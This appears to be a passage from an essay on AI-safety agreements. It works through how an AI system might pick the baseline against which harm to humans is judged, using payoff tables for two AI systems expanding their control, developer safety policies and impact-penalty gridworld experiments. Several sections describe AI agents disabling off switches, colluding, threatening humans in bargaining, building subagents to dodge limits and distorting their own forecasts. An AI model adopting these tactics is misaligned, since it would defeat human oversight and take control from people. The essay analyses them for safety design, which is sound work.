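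Carlson and colleagues also reject the simple version. In one of their cases, X and Y each inject a man with a substance that is harmless alone, and the mixture kills him. Each injection harmed him, since he would have lived without it, but the second condition prevents the two from counting as a joint harm. This seems strange as an account of harm, but it isn't a problem for drafters, who can make a party liable if its own action caused a loss or if it belongs to a group that together caused one. X and Y would both be liable on the first ground.

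Another case is harder for a treaty. X shoots a man dead, and Y, who would have killed him if X had not, then fires at the corpse. The simple version still puts Y in the harmful group. Under a no-harm term, a system that acted too late to cause any loss could therefore share liability with the system that caused all of it. Some drafters might welcome this as a penalty for trying, but they should then forbid attempts explicitly. Carlson and colleagues think the cases show that harming someone means affecting their well-being for the worse, and that no comparison of possible worlds can fully capture this.

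In *What We Together Do*, a draft he labelled very rough, Parfit (1988) withdrew his earlier claim that we need to consider what we do together. He argued that individuals make decisions and only individuals can deserve blame, so each person should do whatever is likely to have the best effects given what others will probably do. He pictured outcomes as a landscape in which better ones are higher. Members of a firing squad stand in a flat valley, where one person's step changes nothing. In other cases, two people stand on a low peak, where a step by either leads down, although together they could reach a higher one.

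Human control is at 20 while A and B are both expanding. It drops to 15 if only one of them stops, and it can reach 60 only if both stop. Parfit's change of mind matters for someone who has to decide alone how to act, but the drafters of an agreement can influence both systems at once. They can use joint liability to get both A and B to stop expanding, whether or not it is a correct theory of blame.

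### What A and B would choose

The drafters' choice of baseline can change which conduct pays. Suppose that A and B care only about their own share of control, and that each decides once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to refrain or expand. The figures are invented, and they fit the running example:

| Outcome | A's control | B's control | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both refrain | 20 | 20 | 60 |
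| A expands alone | 70 | 15 | 15 |
| B expands alone | 15 | 70 | 15 |
| Both expand | 40 | 40 | 20 |

Without a penalty, A does better by expanding, whether or not B does. It gets 70 instead of 20 if B refrains, and 40 instead of 15 if B expands. The same is true of B, so both expand. In Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma, each side has the same incentive to attack, but both end up worse off than if neither had attacked. Here, A and B each get 40 instead of the 20 they would get if both refrained, and only humans are worse off.

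Now suppose someone charges each party 2 units for every unit of human control lost compared with the baseline. Under the plausible-alternative baseline, the judge compares the outcome with what would have happened if A had refrained and B had done what it was doing anyway.

| B's choice | A's choice | Human control | Baseline for A | Loss | Charge | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrain | Refrain | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
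| Refrain | Expand | 15 | 60 | 45 | 90 | 70 − 90 = −20 |
| Expand | Refrain | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Expand | Expand | 20 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

If B refrains, A does better by refraining too (20 rather than −20). If B expands, A does better by expanding (40 rather than 15). The same holds for B, so mutual restraint and mutual expansion are both stable: neither system can gain by changing its choice alone. The charge deters A from expanding alone, but it has no effect when both expand, which both systems prefer to mutual restraint. A higher rate wouldn't help, since any multiple of a zero loss is zero.

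Expanding is risky for A if it can't predict what B will do. If p is the probability that B expands, A expects 60p − 20 from expanding and 20 − 5p from refraining, so it should expand only if p is above about 62%. But the two systems could tell each other their plans, and they might not even need to. Parfit points out in his draft that selfish people can often coordinate without communicating, because an outcome that is clearly best for everyone involved is the obvious one to aim for. For A and B, that is the outcome in which humans lose 40 units.

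### If every party had kept the agreement

The joint-compliance baseline removes the excuse because the judge compares the outcome with what humans would have had if both A and B had refrained, which is 60 in every row. Suppose also that only a party that expanded has to pay.

| B's choice | A's choice | Human control | Baseline | Loss | Charge to A | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrain | Refrain | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
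| Refrain | Expand | 15 | 60 | 45 | 90 | 70 − 90 = −20 |
| Expand | Refrain | 15 | 60 | 45 | 0 | 15 |
| Expand | Expand | 20 | 60 | 40 | 80 | 40 − 80 = −40 |

A now does better by refraining, whatever B does, because it gets 20 instead of −20 in one case and 15 instead of −40 in the other. B faces the same payoffs, so both refrain and humans keep 60 units.

The result depends on who has to pay the charge. If every party owed it, including one that had kept the agreement, A would get 15 − 90 = −75 by refraining while B expanded, and −40 by expanding too, so mutual expansion would be stable again.

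A might also object that charging both it and B for all 40 units counts the same loss twice. If they split the charge, each would be charged 40 and end with 0. A would get 15 by refraining, so on these figures the drafters could split the charge and A would still do better to refrain. Parfit gives a general reason for caution about dividing effects this way. Four people can rescue a hundred trapped miners, but only if all four go. One of them could instead save fifty other people alone. If he credits himself with a quarter of the rescue, he will count only 25 lives, leave to save the fifty, and cause fifty more deaths than if he had stayed. A system whose participation was essential to a seizure could similarly underestimate what its refusal would have saved if it counted only its share of the loss.

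All of this assumes that someone collects the charge. If nobody does, the payoffs are those in the first table and both systems expand. If the collector succeeds with probability q, A expects 70 − 90q from expanding alone, which is less than 20 only if q is above about 56%. Collecting the full amount may also be impossible, because a system that holds 70 units can't give up 90. Taking all 70 would still be enough to deter it, since it would end with 0 instead of 20. But humans with 15 or 20 units of control would struggle to take anything from a system with 70. If the collector is the other AI system, it has to prefer enforcing the rule to sharing the gains, and it has no reason to under the payoffs in the first table.

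The baseline also needs a separate definition of compliance. Defining the baseline as "the condition humans would be in if nobody had breached the no-harm term" is circular if the term forbids only falling below that condition. The agreement must first specify what each party may do, for example that neither may hold more than 20 units. The judge can then estimate what would have happened if both had obeyed. When the rules allow growth or the weather changes, that outcome is still a counterfactual, and it may be harder to estimate than the plausible alternative because it assumes different conduct by several systems at once.

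A more serious objection is that the joint-compliance baseline can require A to make things worse. If B has already decided to expand, A's restraint leaves humans 5 units worse off and A 25 units worse off. Glover raises a similar problem for people who ask "what if everyone did that?" A state that disarms because it would be best if every state disarmed may be destroyed if it is the only one to do so. The drafters could allow A to expand in self-defence, but B would claim the same right, which would bring back the original excuse. A narrower exception might let A resist B as long as it returned to humans whatever it gained above its own 20 units. A could then protect humans without profiting from the breach.

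The baseline can't stop A and B from using systems outside the agreement as an excuse. If a third system, C, never signed and would have taken whatever A and B left, humans would have lost control even if A and B had complied. A and B could then blame C, as they once blamed each other.

### Threats, offers and what humans may expect

Judges would face the same choice between predicted and permitted conduct when an AI system bargains with humans. Suppose A says, "Let me run your ports, and I will leave your hospitals alone." This sounds like a threat if A will otherwise take the hospitals. But if everyone already expects the AI systems to take both, the proposal leaves humans better off than they expected, so A can call it an offer.

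Robert Nozick addressed this ambiguity in his 1969 essay "Coercion". A threat makes the consequences of someone's action worse than they would have been in the normal or expected course of events, and an offer makes them better. But "expected" can mean either what people predict or what morality requires. In his example, an owner beats his slave every morning for reasons unrelated to what the slave does. One day, the owner says he won't beat the slave the next morning if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with the predicted course of events, in which the owner beats him as usual, but a threat compared with the morally required course, in which the owner doesn't beat him at all.

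Nozick suggests that when the two courses differ, the relevant one is whichever the person receiving the proposal prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten, so the owner is threatening him. In another of Nozick's cases, a drug dealer who usually sells to an addict for money says he will now sell only if the addict beats somebody up. Morality doesn't require the dealer to supply drugs, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so this is also a threat.

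The plausible-alternative baseline resembles the predicted course, and the joint-compliance baseline resembles the required course, except that the agreement sets the requirements instead of morality. Under the plausible-alternative baseline, an AI system that regularly took control from humans could sell them small reductions in what it took and count as their benefactor. Following Nozick, the drafters could have the judge use whichever baseline is better for humans. That would protect humans from such bargains. It would also cover a system that began supplying medicines it had no duty to supply and later used them as leverage. However, a generous system could become liable for stopping, so it might prefer never to start. A party might also make threats in order to worsen the predicted course.

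### AI developers and their rivals

AI companies already make some of their safety commitments depend on what competitors do. These commitments are company policies that each company can revise, not agreements among AI systems, but they contain a version of the same excuse and some attempts to limit it.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires before it releases models with dangerous capabilities. It allows OpenAI to adjust those requirements if another developer releases a system with such capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI argues that the rival's release would already have raised the risk to the world, so OpenAI's own safeguards could do less to reduce it. To make such a change, OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the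 change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Under these conditions, OpenAI can't excuse itself just by predicting that somebody else will act badly. But the least careful company can still influence everyone else's standards. If one company's safeguards rate 10 on some scale and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards that rate 3, the first company could drop to 4 if it judged the added risk to be small, because it would still be more protective than the rival.

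Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy went further in this direction with version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide list is close to a joint-compliance standard, but Anthropic presents it as a recommendation and doesn't promise to follow it alone.

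The wider debate concerns "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds to what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues recommended this measure for models that anyone can download in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The measure is appealing because if a chatbot explains something that a search engine finds in seconds, banning the chatbot will protect nobody, and a study of the chatbot alone will exaggerate its danger.

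However, the measure has the same weaknesses as the plausible-alternative baseline. Suppose the yearly chance of some disaster is 1%, and ten companies release models one after another, each adding half a percentage point to the risk. Every company can truthfully report a marginal risk of 0.5 points, but the chance of disaster has risen to 6%. If two companies release equally dangerous models on the same day, each can report a marginal risk of zero, as in Parfit's example of the two gunmen. A regulator could prevent this by also comparing the total risk with the risk on a fixed date, or with what the risk would be if every company had kept to the same standard.

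The developers' argument has some merit. If a rival will go ahead regardless, one company's pause may achieve little and could leave AI development to people who care less about safety. Glover's scientist could make a similar case for taking the weapons job and working slowly. But the argument is strongest for someone whose choices influence nobody else. Glover contrasts the obscure scientist with Bertrand Russell, whose refusal to go along could have made an enormous difference. A leading AI company is in Russell's position, because its competitors watch what it does and use it to justify their own decisions.

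## Baseline choice in impact measures for artificial agents

Nobody can yet test a no-harm term on powerful AI systems, but researchers have tested similar baselines on very simple artificial agents. These agents learn by trial and error to collect reward, a number the designer attaches to outcomes. A designer who wants a robot to carry a box across a room will reward it for delivering the box, but may not think to mention a vase in the way. If the shortest path leads through the vase, the robot will break it.

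No designer can list everything a robot should leave alone. Some researchers therefore use an impact measure, which is a penalty that discourages an agent from changing its surroundings relative to a baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this total reward at each step:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

- sₜ is the state of the agent and its surroundings at step t, and aₜ is what the agent does then.
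- r is the reward for the task.
- s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state, with which the designer compares the actual next state, sₜ₊₁.
- d is the deviation, a measure of how far apart the two states are.
- β is a weight that sets how much the deviation matters compared with the task.

Suppose that the robot loses 1 point of reward by walking round the vase, and that breaking it is a deviation of 0.5. If the penalty weight β is 10, breaking the vase loses the robot 5 points, so it walks round. With the same β, a robot that earns 50 points for making an omelette will still break the eggs, even if that is also a deviation of 0.5. The robot would break the vase if β were 1, because the penalty would be only 0.5 points, and it wouldn't make the omelette if β were 200, because the penalty would be 100 points. The penalty on A and B for each unit of lost human control had the same form, with β at 2.

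### Three technical baselines

An early proposal used a world without the AI as its baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give an AI the utility U = u − μR, where u is its task, R is its impact and μ is the weight on that impact. To define the baseline, they imagine that the signal that turns the AI on has a tiny chance of failing to arrive. The AI then compares how likely various futures are with and without the signal. It would describe those futures with millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. They hope that no system could take over the world without changing some of these facts.

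Later researchers mostly worked with simpler baselines:

- The starting-state baseline is the state in which the agent began: s′ₜ = s₀.
- The inaction baseline is the state at step t if the agent had done nothing since the beginning: s′ₜ = sₜ⁽⁰⁾.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state at step t if the agent had behaved as it did until its latest action, and then done nothing instead: s′ₜ = sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced this one.

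The valley with AI-run irrigation illustrates how these correspond to baselines in an agreement. The starting-state baseline is last year's harvest of 100 tonnes, which is the status quo. The inaction baseline is the 70 tonnes the valley would have produced without the AI's irrigation, which is close to the no-AI baseline. The stepwise baseline is the 95 tonnes it would have produced if the AI had irrigated as usual but not diverted water this year.

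With a stepwise baseline in an agreement, the judge would renew the baseline at every decision. The judge would compare the outcome with what would have happened next, rather than with what went before, as under a status quo baseline with a yearly reset. Since the judge changes only one party's conduct in the counterfactual, this is the plausible-alternative baseline applied to a single decision.

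### Measuring the deviation

The designer also has to choose how to measure the distance between the actual state and the baseline. One measure, unreachability, is based on how hard it would be for the agent to reach the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x, written R(x; y), as γᴺ, where N is the number of steps on the best route and γ is a number such as 0.99. (If chance affects the route, they use the expected value of γᴺ.) With γ = 0.99, reachability is 1 if the agent is already in state y, about 0.90 if it is ten steps away, and 0 if it can never get there. Unreachability is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state from the actual state.

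This measure treats every irreversible act alike. If the agent can't restore the baseline after breaking one vase, it receives the maximum penalty of 1, and it would receive the same penalty for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1 / |S|) × Σ max{0, R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s)}

S is the set of all possible states, and |S| is the number of states in it. For each state s in S, the formula measures how much harder s is to reach from the actual state than from the baseline state, with a loss of zero if s is no harder to reach. It then averages the losses over all states.

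Suppose there are 100 states and γ is 1, so each state is either reachable or not. If an action cuts off 5 states that the agent could have reached from the baseline, the deviation is 0.05, and if it cuts off 60, the deviation is 0.60. An action that cuts off 5 states and opens up 10 others still has a deviation of 0.05, because the formula discards gains before adding up the losses.

Turner and colleagues replaced states with goals. Their attainable utility measure starts from a set of extra goals, each with its own reward, which the agent doesn't actually pursue:

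penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward for goal i that the agent could expect to collect over time if it first did a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The vertical bars make this a two-sided penalty, which counts gains in the agent's abilities as well as losses, while relative reachability, as defined above, is one-sided. An act that wrecks a room changes the agent's prospects for many goals, so the designer doesn't have to choose the right ones. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random and found that as few as five were enough to prevent unwanted damage in one test.

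### The diner's sushi

Krakovna and colleagues compared the baselines in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. Their agents used tabular Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of estimates of each action's value in each state and updates it after every step. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. It acted at random at first, explored less and less over the first 9,000 episodes, and then stopped exploring. The researchers averaged the results over 20 runs with different random seeds and scaled the scores so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 meant the undesired behaviour.

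In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a diner. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly without touching the dish. An agent with no impact penalty scored 0.8, so it left the dish alone most of the time. With the starting-state baseline, agents penalized using either relative reachability or attainable utility scored 0 because they took the sushi off the belt. The starting state can't be restored once the diner has eaten, so these agents reduced their penalty by preventing the meal.

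Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. It disappeared with the inaction and stepwise baselines, because the diner would also have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing. Turner and colleagues found interference in a different gridworld, where an agent with a starting-state penalty went out of its way to block a pallet moving towards a person.

These results support the earlier worry that an AI system held responsible for every change from the status quo would stop people from striking or from electing a risky government. The agent kept the diner from eating the sushi even though its task involved neither. An AI system penalized whenever humans gave up control might likewise try to prevent a referendum on whether an AI should run the hospitals, even if its own task had nothing to do with hospitals.

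With the starting-state baseline, the unreachability penalty didn't cause interference, but only because the agent could not return to the exact starting state whatever it did. Its penalty was therefore always at the maximum and didn't influence its choices. An agreement with an all-or-nothing penalty would have the same defect, since a party already in breach would face no further penalty.

Another gridworld shows why the size of the loss matters. A box blocks the way to the goal, and the agent can either take a short route by pushing it into a corner, where it stays permanently, or take a longer route by pushing it aside. Both moves prevent an exact return to the starting position, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Unreachability scored 0 with every baseline, while relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1. Similarly, a judge who recorded only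 whether humans had lost something irreversibly would treat closing a village hall the same as abolishing a parliament.

### The vase that goes back on the belt

In the gridworld that caused problems for the inaction baseline, a vase moves along a belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off. With the inaction baseline, the agent rescued the vase under most of the penalties, collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so it counts as a deviation from the baseline for as long as it stays intact.

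An example with invented figures illustrates the incentive. Suppose the agent loses 2 points for each step at which the vase's fate differs from the baseline. The agent has 18 steps left after the rescue, and a vase put back on the belt breaks after 3 steps.

| After the rescue | Total with the inaction baseline | Total with the stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaves the vase safe | 50 − 18 × 2 = 14 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
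| The agent puts it back to break | 50 − 3 × 2 = 44 | 50 − 2 × 2 = 46 |

With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so putting it back would be a new deviation with its own penalty. Every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues combined with the stepwise baseline avoided offsetting. Some penalties that counted only irreversible changes also avoided it with the inaction baseline. The agent could always put the vase back, so the rescue incurred no penalty to offset.

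An agreement with a no-AI baseline can create a problem similar to the vase example. If the agreement penalised every departure from a world without AI, a company's system that had already been paid for curing a disease would have a reason to withdraw the cure. A no-harm term would not normally have this effect, because it counts only losses to humans, and better health isn't a loss. But under such a term, the same baseline lets the cure offset a later loss, as when A used its cancer treatment to excuse higher food prices. Both problems come from comparing the total effect of everything a system has done with a world in which it did nothing.

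Some offsetting is desirable. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, and gives it no credit for closing the door behind it. Similarly, if A took 10 units of control from humans last year and was penalized then, a baseline renewed at each decision would give A no reason to return them. The inaction baseline would give A a reason, because the penalty would continue until A returned them.

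Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, think that undoing recent changes is often harmless, but that reversing old ones could hurt people who have since made plans around them. Lindner and colleagues suggest that an agent should be free to undo what it did as a means to its goal, such as opening the door, but not the consequences of reaching the goal, such as the survival of the vase on the belt. If A took over a country's power grid to run the laboratory that found a cure, drafters could use this rule to require A to return the grid and forbid it to withdraw the cure. Lindner and colleagues point out that applying this distinction requires a map of what caused what, and that many tasks have no clear moment of completion.

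### The off switch

The choice between one-sided and two-sided penalties matters most when humans want to turn an agent off. Krakovna and colleagues tested their own agents in a gridworld that Turner and colleagues designed, where an agent shuts down before it can reach its goal unless it disables its off switch within the first two steps. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch if the relative reachability or attainable utility penalty counted only decreases, and left it alone if the penalty also counted increases.

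Suppose an agent that disables its off switch could reach 80 of 100 states. In the inaction baseline the agent is off, so it can reach none. The one-sided penalty is 0 because no state has become harder to reach. The two-sided penalty is 0.8 because disabling the switch has made 80% of the states reachable.

Turner and colleagues obtained a similar result with the stepwise baseline. Their full method, whose penalty counted both increases and decreases, passed all five of their tests, including the off-switch test. A version that counted only decreases passed the other four but disabled the off switch.

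The two teams got different results with the starting-state baseline. None of the penalties that Krakovna and colleagues tested with it led the agent to disable the off switch. They think this is probably because disabling the switch is irreversible. Turner and colleagues' agent did disable it when they tested this baseline. Their agent planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world, while Krakovna and colleagues' agent learned by trial and error, so the difference may come from the agents. Either way, the experiments don't establish that a status quo baseline would keep AI systems from resisting shutdown.

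Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that two-sided penalties also discourage an agent from making changes that people would welcome. An agreement could avoid this by counting losses, but not gains, in human control, while still counting gains in an AI system's own power. In the example of A and B, A's rise from 20 units to 40 would then count even if a judge accepted A's excuse about what humans would otherwise have lost.

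A party could evade a limit on its power by giving power to something else. Naiff and Goel describe an argument by Stuart Armstrong that an agent can avoid a penalty on increases in its abilities by building a second agent, since the penalty covers only the first. The first agent might also persuade a human to act for it. A limit of 20 units on A's power would therefore have to include power held by anything A creates or anyone acting for A.

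### When doing nothing isn't safe

Both inaction baselines assume that an agent does no damage by stopping. This is true of a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues point out that a car with nobody steering it will crash. If a crash is the baseline, a driving agent can do a great deal of harm without any penalty. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that spills coffee in the car on a winding road and is not penalized, because the coffee would also have spilled in a crash. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, add that the agent might conclude that the least disruptive action is to stop steering.

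The coffee case allows the same excuse as the military drone case, in which the victims would have died anyway. The excuse is worse in the coffee case because the agent is also the reason the alternative is so bad, as when A runs a power grid and stopping would cause a blackout.

A designer can choose a safer baseline than doing nothing, such as following the road, but Lindner and colleagues think that this takes expert knowledge of each task and isn't always feasible. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) attributes another option to Kosoy, which is to compare an agent's performance with that of an agent that always hands the decision to a human. This baseline would have suited Bob, who complained that his car steered into the fence without alerting him. But it is only as safe as the human is competent, and people who hadn't run a grid for twenty years might do little better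 than leaving it unattended.

Delayed effects cause a different problem for the stepwise baseline. Suppose an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is intact at the next step, so there is little to penalise. By the time it breaks, doing nothing would also lead to a broken vase, so the damage is part of the baseline. Researchers deal with this by running two simulations of the future, called rollouts, one from the state after the agent's action and one from the state after inaction. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent receives a penalty when it puts the vase on the belt.

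The usual rollout assumes that the agent does nothing after the action being judged. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent may jump with a good plan for landing, but never carries it out in the rollout. A judge would need a better method for an AI system that spends three years weakening a regulator. The loss of control would come from the whole plan, and no single meeting or donation would change much if the system stopped there.

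Small acts can also have large effects that nobody intended. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on election day. He eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and decides the election. Compared with a world in which the AI did nothing, making breakfast changed who governs. Lindner and colleagues warn that in environments this sensitive, a strong penalty stops the agent from doing anything, while a weak one allows real damage. The problem gets worse as agents get better at predicting the consequences of their actions.

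Armstrong and Levinstein suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of single histories. Suppose an AI serves someone apricots for breakfast before an election. If each candidate had an even chance beforehand and nobody could predict how the apricots would affect the result, the AI had no foreseeable impact on it. Wainwright and Eckersley applied a similar idea in SafeLife, a set of gridworlds with patterns that grow, collapse and spread in ways that are hard to predict. They sample 1,000 states that follow an agent's run and 1,000 from a run without the agent, and compare the averages.

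The method has a margin of error where the surroundings change at random, because two samples without any agent still differ by roughly 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells. A judge who used a similar test would have to tolerate differences of that size, and a party could use the tolerance to take control in small steps. Wainwright and Eckersley used their comparison only to grade agents after training, and they regard choosing the best baseline for training as an unsolved problem.

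Even a perfect baseline doesn't determine which changes are bad. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases relative to an idle plant. The AI might choose a reaction that produces a small amount of poison over one that produces a large amount of oxygen. A no-harm term therefore has to specify both the baseline and what is measured against it.

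The penalty's weight is also hard to set. A cautious designer might start with a penalty so heavy that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein fear that a million steps might change nothing and the next might take the agent from inaction to danger without passing through a safe range.

### Research from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has extended the penalties to new problems without settling the choice of baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) still uses stepwise inaction, with a penalty that counts only decreases. Its gridworlds are based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a vat to save a child who had fallen into it. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, and it receives no reward for saving anyone.

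In one version, a vat with a person inside stands on the shortest route. An agent that pursued only the goal smashed the vat in 98.7% of episodes, accidentally rescuing the person. With the impact penalty added, the agent nearly always left the vat intact and rescued the person in only 0.3% of episodes. The researchers then added a term that estimates how much better or worse off the other person would be than if the agent did nothing. The rescue rate rose to 99.8%, and in a similar world with nobody in the vat, the agent left the vat intact 99.2% of the time.

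This experiment clearly shows a penalty on change preventing something good. It also shows the limits of a no-harm term. An AI system that left a person in a vat would comply with the term, because the person would be no worse off than if the system had done nothing. Tong and colleagues had to add concern for the other person separately, and drafters would likewise have to add a duty to rescue.

Other work includes a reference action in the agent's objective. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a weighted rate of harm, measured against that reference, from an action's outcome. The designer can fix the reference in advance or take it from an existing policy, and it plays the same role as the default action in Richens and colleagues' formula. Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility to language-model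 agents. It uses weaker overseers to score departures from a cautious action and adjusts the penalty's weight as failures occur. Both methods still require someone to choose the comparison action.

*RLVP* (2026) reports that agents trained with a penalty and no reward for the task collapsed into inaction, with a success rate of zero on every random seed. AI parties to an agreement would have goals of their own, so they would be unlikely to stop working altogether. But a system that gave more weight to avoiding liability than to doing its work might well shut down a service that people needed.

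### From one agent to several parties

The gridworld experiments show that a penalty meant to prevent damage can give an agent a reason to cause it, and that changing only the baseline can remove that reason. But Krakovna and colleagues had advantages that no judge would have. They had a perfect simulator, so they knew exactly what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. They also tried eight values of β, from 0.1 to 300, for each penalty. They kept the value that did best on a hidden score representing what they really wanted, but a judge who had such a score for human control would hardly need a baseline.

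Relative reachability is also hard to scale. Its exact form compares every state with every other, so a world with 1,000 states requires a million comparisons. Krakovna and colleagues say this is impractical for anything more complex than a gridworld, and suggest using a set of representative states instead.

The measures also protect the agent's options when they should protect people's. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes this problem in attainable utility and a related measure based on future tasks. Relative reachability measures no loss if a robot locks people in a room and keeps the key, because the robot can still reach every state it could reach before.

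Drafters could adapt the formula to measure which outcomes humans can still bring about. Suppose they list 50, such as dismissing the managers of a hospital, closing a data centre or repealing a law. If humans could have achieved 45 of them in the baseline and can now achieve only 36 of those 45, the deviation is 9/50, or 0.18. New powers would not offset the loss, because the formula counts only losses. This would at least give a definite measure of human control, although the parties would argue about which outcomes to list and how easily humans could achieve each one.

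More fundamentally, B responds to A's choices, whereas the belt and the diner don't respond to the agent's. The baseline that did best in the gridworlds therefore lets A excuse its expansion by pointing to what B would have done, as the plausible-alternative baseline does.

Armstrong and Levinstein saw that several low-impact systems might have a large impact together, and they found a use for this. In their example, two AIs must aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One calculates the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each acts as if the other were switched off. Neither coordinate alone would make the laser hit anything, so each AI counts as having little impact, but together they deflect the asteroid. Two systems could split up the work of seizing a government in the same way. Armstrong and Levinstein's remedy is to make each AI indifferent to the other's existence,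 which works only if a designer controls both and they can't observe each other. Rival systems that had signed an agreement would know about each other from the start.

Finally, a designer chooses the baseline for an agent and builds the penalty into its reward, and the agent has no opportunity to object. In an agreement, A, B and the humans' representative would each argue for a different baseline, and would then disagree about the facts. In the valley, the AI would argue for a baseline of 70 tonnes, which the farmers would have harvested without it, while the farmers would argue for last year's 100.

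Even a single agent may not be a reliable source for its own baseline. Naiff and Goel point out that outside a gridworld, an agent has to use its own imperfect model of the world to predict what would happen without its action. It then has an incentive to distort that model, because if it believes a vase is about to fall anyway, it can knock the vase over without a penalty. Naiff and Goel found very little research on this problem, although they consider it as important as the choice of baseline.

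## How a party can move the baseline in its own favour

An agent can distort its own forecast so that the vase appears to be falling anyway, which gives it a more convenient baseline without changing the rule that defines it. To get the same advantage, a party to a no-harm term can worsen what would happen without that party, treat humans worse during the period that sets the baseline, bias the forecast, or control the model and data from which a judge computes the counterfactual. Companies have done similar things under schemes that pay them for improving on a baseline, since they too gain when the alternative looks worse than it was.

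### Worsening the alternative

In the example of systems A and B, humans ended up with 20 units of control and would have had 15 if A had refrained. Suppose B can credibly threaten to cut human control to 5 units if A refrains. Under the plausible-alternative baseline, the loss caused by A is then max{0, 5 − 20} = 0, and A seems to have saved 15 units instead of 5. A could take another 15 units and the measured loss would still be zero. If the two systems have an understanding, B can make the threat as a favour to A, and A can do the same for B. B never has to carry out the threat, so nobody learns whether it would have.

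The joint-compliance baseline would stay at 60, because B would breach the agreement by carrying out the threat. But the parties first have to negotiate the limits that define compliance, and threats affect negotiations too. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier theory of bargaining to cover them. Each side first chooses a threat, which it must carry out if the talks fail. Together the two threats fix what each side gets without a deal. The sides then agree on the division that maximises the product of their gains over those amounts. For humans (H) and B, that product is:

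(x_H − d_H) × (x_B − d_B)

Here x is what a side gets from the deal and d is what it gets without one. Suppose humans and B are dividing 80 units of control, with A's 20 set aside, and each side values every unit equally.

| | Humans without a deal | B without a deal | Humans with a deal | B with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B makes no threat | 50 | 10 | 60 | 20 |
| B threatens to cut humans to 5 | 5 | 5 | 40 | 40 |

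Making the threat doubles what B gets from the deal, although carrying it out would leave B with 5 units instead of 10. On these assumptions humans receive 40 + (d_H − d_B)/2, so B gains from any threat that would hurt humans more than it hurts B. B can also truthfully say that the deal leaves humans 35 units better off than they would be without it. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, a post in an online series on bargaining theory, describes a version for larger groups, in which the players split into two coalitions and each coalition tries to maximise its own utility minus the other's.

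The threat works only if humans believe it, and they have some reason to doubt that B would give up 5 units out of spite. In Nash's model this doubt doesn't arise, because each side is bound to carry out its threat. An AI system might bind itself in a similar way by building a subsystem that carries out the threat automatically.

Factories raised their baseline emissions for profit under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that let projects earn credits for cutting greenhouse gases. Plants that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas, as waste. They earned credits for destroying HFC-23 that they would otherwise have released. If a plant raised its waste from 100 tonnes to 150 and destroyed all of it, it could claim credit for 150 tonnes, although it would have released only 100 without the scheme. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may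 not be that bad after all, study suggests*, plants could destroy the gas for less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while credits peaked above €24 in 2008.

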